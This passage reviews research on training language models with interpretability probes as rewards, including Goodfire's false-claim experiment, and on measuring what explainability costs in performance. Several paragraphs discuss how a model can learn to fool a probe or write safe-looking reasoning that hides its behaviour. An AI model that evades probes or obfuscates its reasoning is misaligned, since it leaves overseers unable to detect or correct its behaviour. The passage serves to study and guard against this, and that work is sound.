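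The company Goodfire is trying something closer to what the critics reject. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, accepts that a model can learn to fool a probe if developers simply add the probe to the loss. He argues that other methods avoid this by "not fighting backprop", meaning they don't try to stop a model from learning what its training data requires. He also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Faster tools such as sparse autoencoders would guide training, and slower ones such as activation oracles would be kept for testing.

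In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson (2026) asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One person replied that selecting which parts of a training update to apply would be safe only if people could interpret all the parts. Since they can't, the person argued, the training pressure would move to the parts they don't understand.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes a middle position in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises a proxy, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He thinks an intervention has to be extremely robust if a model can only do well at its task by defeating it. If the model can do well another way, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that alternative is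 to learn. This would explain why the X-ray penalty works when the lungs are informative.

He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, because they push the model to become harder for any probe to read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards. He also questions how much there is to lose at present, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on a model's internals.

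His critics reply that developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning and the internals, but those who train on internals may have nothing left to check. They also expect AI companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools, and some may keep working when others fail. He says nobody knows yet whether they will, or whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one.

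### An experiment with probes as rewards

The most detailed recent test comes from Goodfire itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims. Their system has four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The model reconsiders each suspicious claim and then keeps, withdraws or corrects it.
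3. Two further probes estimate whether the withdrawal or correction succeeded.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a high estimate, provided the text is also legible and relevant.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, labeled the probes' training data. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore affect its reward only by writing different text, so training did not directly reward changes to its activations.

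The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from putting corrections into the text, which made later claims more accurate, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 10 from changes in the model's unaided answers. Even without reinforcement learning, inserting corrections made later claims more accurate, lowering the number of false claims by 24.9%, according to Goodfire's research summary *Features as Rewards* (2026).

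Training barely changed performance. The average score on ten standard tests was 63.4% before and after, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Without inserted corrections, the model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't improved by making fewer claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

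The reward probes also remained useful after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 possible corrections, and this worked about as well with the trained model's activations as with the original model's. This is evidence that using a probe as a reward doesn't always ruin it. But the comparison used a single training run, and they say that more optimisation might change the result.

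Gemini also graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If it wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation would miss it. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. The experiment was also a fairly favourable case, because the model already represented much of the information it needed to correct itself. It doesn't show what would happen if earning the reward honestly meant doing much worse at the task.

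### Measures kept out of training

In the invented example, the developer could see the problem only because training didn't use people's predictions. Developers should therefore keep at least one measure of explainability out of the training objective. The circuit sizes that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report meet this condition, and so does Steerling-8B's concept alignment. Steerling-8B's concept loss and independence loss don't, because they are terms in its training objective.

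Training can still affect a measure that isn't in the objective. For example, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start writing safe-looking reasoning. Choosing between finished models is a form of optimisation too. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally explainable models and measures each one's explainability with a standard error of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will score about 9 points above the average by chance alone, so the developer needs to measure it again on a new sample to find out how explainable it is.

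The measures should also differ enough that they are unlikely to fail together. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. The activation oracles he would keep for testing also missed more than half of the planted behaviours in the experiment with model organisms, even in directly trained models. With the softmax linear unit, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones made the same neurons seem less interpretable.

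Checks by people are harder to exploit through training, because people can notice faults that no automated score was designed to detect. Each check needs many new examples. To reliably detect the fall from 59% to 56% in the invented example, a developer would need roughly 4,000 human predictions at each of the two steps. With 100 at each step, random variation would usually hide the fall. An anonymous proposal, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, recommends that a company also keep and evaluate the version of a model that existed before any training on interpretability tools, and make it as widely available as the new one.

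Finally, a developer can limit how strongly training optimizes the score, for example by rewarding improvements only up to a threshold. If the threshold for the description score in the example is 67, training stops rewarding improvements after the second step, before any single-word features appear. A threshold of 72 would push the network past the point where raising the score stops helping people. The developer can't tell from the score where that point is, and has to look for it with the measures that training doesn't use.

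## How to measure the cost and compare trade-offs

Even with a trustworthy measure of explainability, a developer still has to choose an ordinary model to compare the explainable one with. That choice can determine whether there seems to be a trade-off.

### What to hold equal

Suppose a sparse model has 1 billion non-zero weights and a loss of 2.50 nats. It took 9 units of computation to train, and it needs three times as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 1 billion weights. The table compares it with four ordinary models, each equal to it in one respect. The numbers are invented, but they follow the curves that Madsen and colleagues fitted for ordinary next-token models. If C is the computation used in training, loss is proportional to C^(−0.060) and the best model size is proportional to C^0.528.

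| Held equal | Training compute | Compute per token | Loss (nats) | The sparse model seems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 3 | 1 | 2.56 | 0.06 nats better |
| Training compute | 9 | 1.8 | 2.40 | 0.10 nats worse |
| Compute per token | 24 | 3 | 2.26 | 0.24 nats worse |
| Loss | 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.50 | about twice as expensive to train |

Comparing the sparse model with an ordinary one that has the same number of non-zero weights hides the trade-off, because training the sparse model took three times as much compute. The positions of the non-zero weights also store information. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, each position holds about 11 bits in addition to the weight's value, so two networks with equal numbers of non-zero weights can differ in capacity.

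Comparing models with transformers of the same size can mislead in the same way when the explainable model has extra parts. By Madsen and colleagues' formula, adding the concept module nearly triples the computation per token for their smallest transformer and increases it by about 4% for the largest one listed for their scaling study, which has 5.7 billion parameters. They avoid this problem by counting the module's computation in each model's budget.

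Matching on training compute suits a developer with a fixed training budget. Matching on inference compute matters more for a model that will answer billions of questions, or one that is easier to monitor because it reasons for longer. But matching on inference compute can exaggerate the trade-off. The ordinary model in the third row used 2.7 times as much training compute as the sparse one, which explains part of its 0.24-nat lead. A developer who knows roughly how much a model will be used can match on the total of training and inference compute.

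When two models are matched on loss, the whole penalty for explainability appears as extra compute. Gao and colleagues found circuits 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one of similar loss. That comparison measures only the benefit of sparsity, so a reader also needs their separate estimate that it takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

### Converting loss into compute

It is hard to judge whether 0.1 nats is a lot. The compute multiplier expresses the gap in something developers pay for. If two models lie on the same curve with an exponent of −0.060, then

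L₂ / L₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^(−0.060)

and raising both sides to the power −1/0.060 gives

C₁ / C₂ = (L₂ / L₁)^16.7

A model with 5% higher loss than another performs like an ordinary model trained with about 1/2.3 of the compute, since 1.05^16.7 is about 2.3. Because the exponent is large, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute.

This formula assumes that loss can fall towards zero. With an irreducible loss L∞, compute can reduce only the part above it:

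L = L∞ + b · C^(−γ)

C₁ / C₂ = ((L₂ − L∞) / (L₁ − L∞))^(1/γ)

Madsen and colleagues estimate L∞ at 1.86 nats for their ordinary next-token models. The table uses this value and a γ of 0.18, which makes the two formulas agree for small gaps near a loss of 2.8 nats.

| How much higher the loss is | Multiplier without L∞ | With L∞, better model at 2.8 nats | With L∞, better model at 2.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
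| 1% | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 4.3 | 16 |

At a loss of 2.2 nats, only 0.34 nats are left to remove. A 10% gap is 0.22 nats, about two thirds of the remainder, so closing it takes far more compute. A penalty that stays constant in nats can therefore take more and more compute to close as models improve, so a claim that explainability has a "fixed" penalty should state the unit.

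The multiplier near the floor is also very uncertain. The 90% interval for L∞ runs from 1.52 to 1.93 nats. With γ adjusted to match, the table's multiplier of 16 could be anything from about 8 to 22. The ordinary models' budgets differed by a factor of only 17, so a multiplier much larger than that relies on extrapolation.

If the explainable model improves with compute at a different rate from ordinary models, the measured compute gap also depends on which model's scaling curve is used. For example, an explainable model might have a loss 10% higher than an ordinary model trained with the same compute. Under the ordinary models' exponent, it has used 4.9 times as much compute as an ordinary model would need to reach that higher loss. To match the better model, the explainable model would need 3.9 times its current compute, using the exponent of −0.070 that Madsen and colleagues found for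 next-token models with concepts.

Diffusion models add a further complication because developers can only estimate their loss. Madsen and colleagues applied four estimators to the same ordinary diffusion models and got exponents from −0.039 to −0.071 for how loss changes with compute. A 10% gap in loss would correspond to 11.5 times the compute with the first exponent and 3.8 times with the second. The loss estimates also differed by up to one nat, so a comparison needs to use the same estimator for both models.

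### The price of a complete post hoc explanation

The same accounting applies to a model trained only for performance. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute, a multiplier of about 10. On the curve for Guide Labs' ordinary models, that multiplier would correspond to a loss about 15% higher.

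The autoencoder nevertheless scored 98.2% on loss recovered, because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss far more than replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to convert the loss into compute. Some papers still use the older score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports it for autoencoders that store fewer numbers.

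Using the autoencoder only to read GPT-4's activations doesn't reduce the model's performance, but the explanation leaves out something that performance depends on. The loss equivalent to a tenfold cut in training compute arises only if the model has to run on the explained part alone.

The performance loss from a complete explanation would probably be larger than this figure. The reconstruction covers only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and describes what is represented there but not how the network computed it. Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better, but larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. The error followed a curve with an irreducible term, so some of the activations may have structure that this kind of autoencoder can't capture at any size.

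Newer methods try to explain the computation itself. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. For each input, their method identifies the few pieces that the model needs. Keeping every piece leaves the model unchanged, so the explanation can lower performance only when the pieces it treats as unnecessary are removed. The size of the drop then depends on how strict the removal test is. The researchers train the pieces to withstand the most damaging removals, a stricter test than removing pieces at random.

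They compared this with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once, and reported a better balance between the number of active parts and the accuracy of the output. This is a broader test than replacing one layer, but the model is far smaller than GPT-4, so the results are not a basis for revising the tenfold figure.

### Comparing whole fronts

A single multiplier describes one explainable model. To compare two training methods, researchers need several models from each, covering a range of compromises. Suppose method P produces three models and method Q produces two:

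- P: 2.0 nats and 900 connections, 2.3 nats and 300, 3.5 nats and 20
- Q: 2.2 nats and 500 connections, 2.8 nats and 60

No model here dominates another. Hypervolume summarises each front as a single number, the area of all the results that at least one of its models dominates, up to a chosen reference point. A larger area is better. With a reference point of 4.0 nats and 1,000 connections, the area for P consists of three strips:

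(2.3 − 2.0) × (1,000 − 900) = 30

(3.5 − 2.3) × (1,000 − 300) = 840

(4.0 − 3.5) × (1,000 − 20) = 490

P's total is 1,360. The same calculation gives 300 + 1,128 = 1,428 for Q, so Q seems better. But more than a third of P's area comes from a model with a loss of 3.5 nats, which may be too inaccurate to use. Moving the reference point to 3.0 nats removes that model and reverses the ranking.

| Reference point | Scale for connections | P | Q |
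|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 nats, 1,000 connections | Ordinary | 1,360 | **1,428** |
| 3.0 nats, 1,000 connections | Ordinary | **520** | 488 |
| 3.0 nats, 1,000 connections | Logarithmic | 0.38 | **0.42** |

Counting connections in thousands would divide both areas by 1,000 without changing their ranking. A logarithmic scale changes the ranking because going from 100 connections to 10 then counts as much as going from 1,000 to 100. Neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale is correct in general. Researchers should choose the scale and the reference point before seeing the results. The reference point should combine the worst loss and the largest explanation that anyone would accept.

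Hypervolume also tends to grow with the number of models, so both methods should get the same total compute. Publishing every model's coordinates lets readers try other reference points. It also lets them answer more practical questions, such as which method has the lower loss among explanations of at most 300 connections. Here, P has the lower loss, at 2.3 nats against 2.8.

### Chance and tuning

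Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose losses near 2.5 nats vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The difference in loss between one explainable model and one ordinary model then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.028 nats, or 1.1% of the loss. That margin is equivalent to a factor of 1.2 in compute in either direction. Training three of each model reduces the factor to 1.1.

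Repeated runs are most convincing when the result also holds under changes to the set-up. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares autoencoders with transcoders using three random seeds for each configuration, two levels of sparsity and several ways of enforcing it. The transcoders did better on every measure in every configuration, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Madsen and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the deviations from their fitted curves instead of repeating runs, so the intervals don't directly show how much a second run would differ.

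Tuning can also make explainability appear to reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues used one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every model in the scaling study, but the same rate may suit one architecture better than another. Gao and colleagues found that networks with fewer non-zero weights need a higher rate, and they searched for a good one in every experiment.

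Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the baseline. The sparse-weights team found a bug that made some parts of the network sparse too abruptly, but kept it because fixing it seemed to make both the loss and the circuits slightly worse. Keeping what works is a sensible way to improve a method, but a fair comparison requires about as many attempts at tuning the ordinary model. The team also warns that it changed settings over time, so numbers from different plots are hard to compare.

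### Skills that an average hides

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a gap of 0.01 nats could mean that a model is slightly worse everywhere, or that it is a full nat worse on 1% of tokens and equal on the rest. Users will notice the second kind of gap if those tokens are the answers to arithmetic problems.

Training loss and average scores can both hide changes in individual skills, as Steerling-8B shows. In the second half of its pretraining, the loss levelled off while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. Scores on two other tests held steady. The team attributed the drop to a schedule that hid too many tokens, and compared two schedules in short runs of further training on 10 billion tokens. With the schedule that hid fewer tokens, Steerling-8B scored 41.6% on MMLU and 32.8% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. With the one that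 hid more, it scored 28.0% and 35.5%. The averages over seven tests were 37.6% and 35.9%, which hides the nearly 14-point difference on MMLU and the small difference in the other direction on GSM8K.

The concept module didn't cause this drop, but explainability could have similarly uneven effects. The softmax linear unit models, for example, had nearly the same loss as ordinary ones but seemed better at arithmetic and worse at general knowledge. Gao and colleagues checked for such differences by comparing losses on individual tokens. Their sparse and dense models had high losses on largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. This makes large differences in skill less likely, though a strong overall correlation could still hide a difference in a rare skill.

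Small models may guess at random on a hard multiple-choice test whatever their architecture, so their scores may not show which architecture is better. For models with about a billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct letter compared with the other options. This can show progress before the model gets more answers right.

### What a study should report

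A study of performance and explainability as joint objectives should report:

1. An ordinary baseline trained on the same data, with as similar an architecture as possible.
2. The quantity held equal, and the parameters, training compute and inference compute of both models.
3. The gap in nats and as a compute multiplier, with the curve used for the conversion.
4. Several models along the front, with their coordinates.
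5. At least one measure of explainability that training did not optimise.
6. The variation between repeated training runs.
7. The number of tuning attempts for each method.
8. Scores for separate skills as well as the average.

The table applies this list to three of the main studies. For reasoning text, OpenAI's comparison of small and large models covers a range of performance levels and counts inference compute, but OpenAI trained each model only once.

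| Item | Gao and colleagues, sparse weights | Madsen and colleagues, named concepts | Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | Yes | Yes, but not at 8 billion parameters | Yes, GPT-4 itself |
| Held equal | Loss | Training compute | The language model |
| Compute multiplier | Roughly 100 to 1,000 | No, only exponents | About 10 |
| Several points on the front | Yes | No, one weighting of the objectives | Yes, for reconstruction and sparsity |
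| Measure kept out of training | Yes, circuit size | One of four | Yes, several |
| Repeated runs | No, one model of each kind in the main comparison | No | No, one autoencoder for the main figure |
| Tuning | Learning rate chosen for each experiment | One learning rate for all models | Autoencoder only |
| Separate skills | No, but losses on individual tokens | Yes, but without a matched baseline | No, only loss |

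Guide Labs could calculate a multiplier without training new models. Its models with and without concepts share two compute budgets, and a third pair of budgets differs by only 10%. For each pair, subtracting the lowest loss without concepts from the lowest loss with them would give the gap in nats. This gap would probably be smaller for larger models, because the concept module makes up a larger share of a small model.
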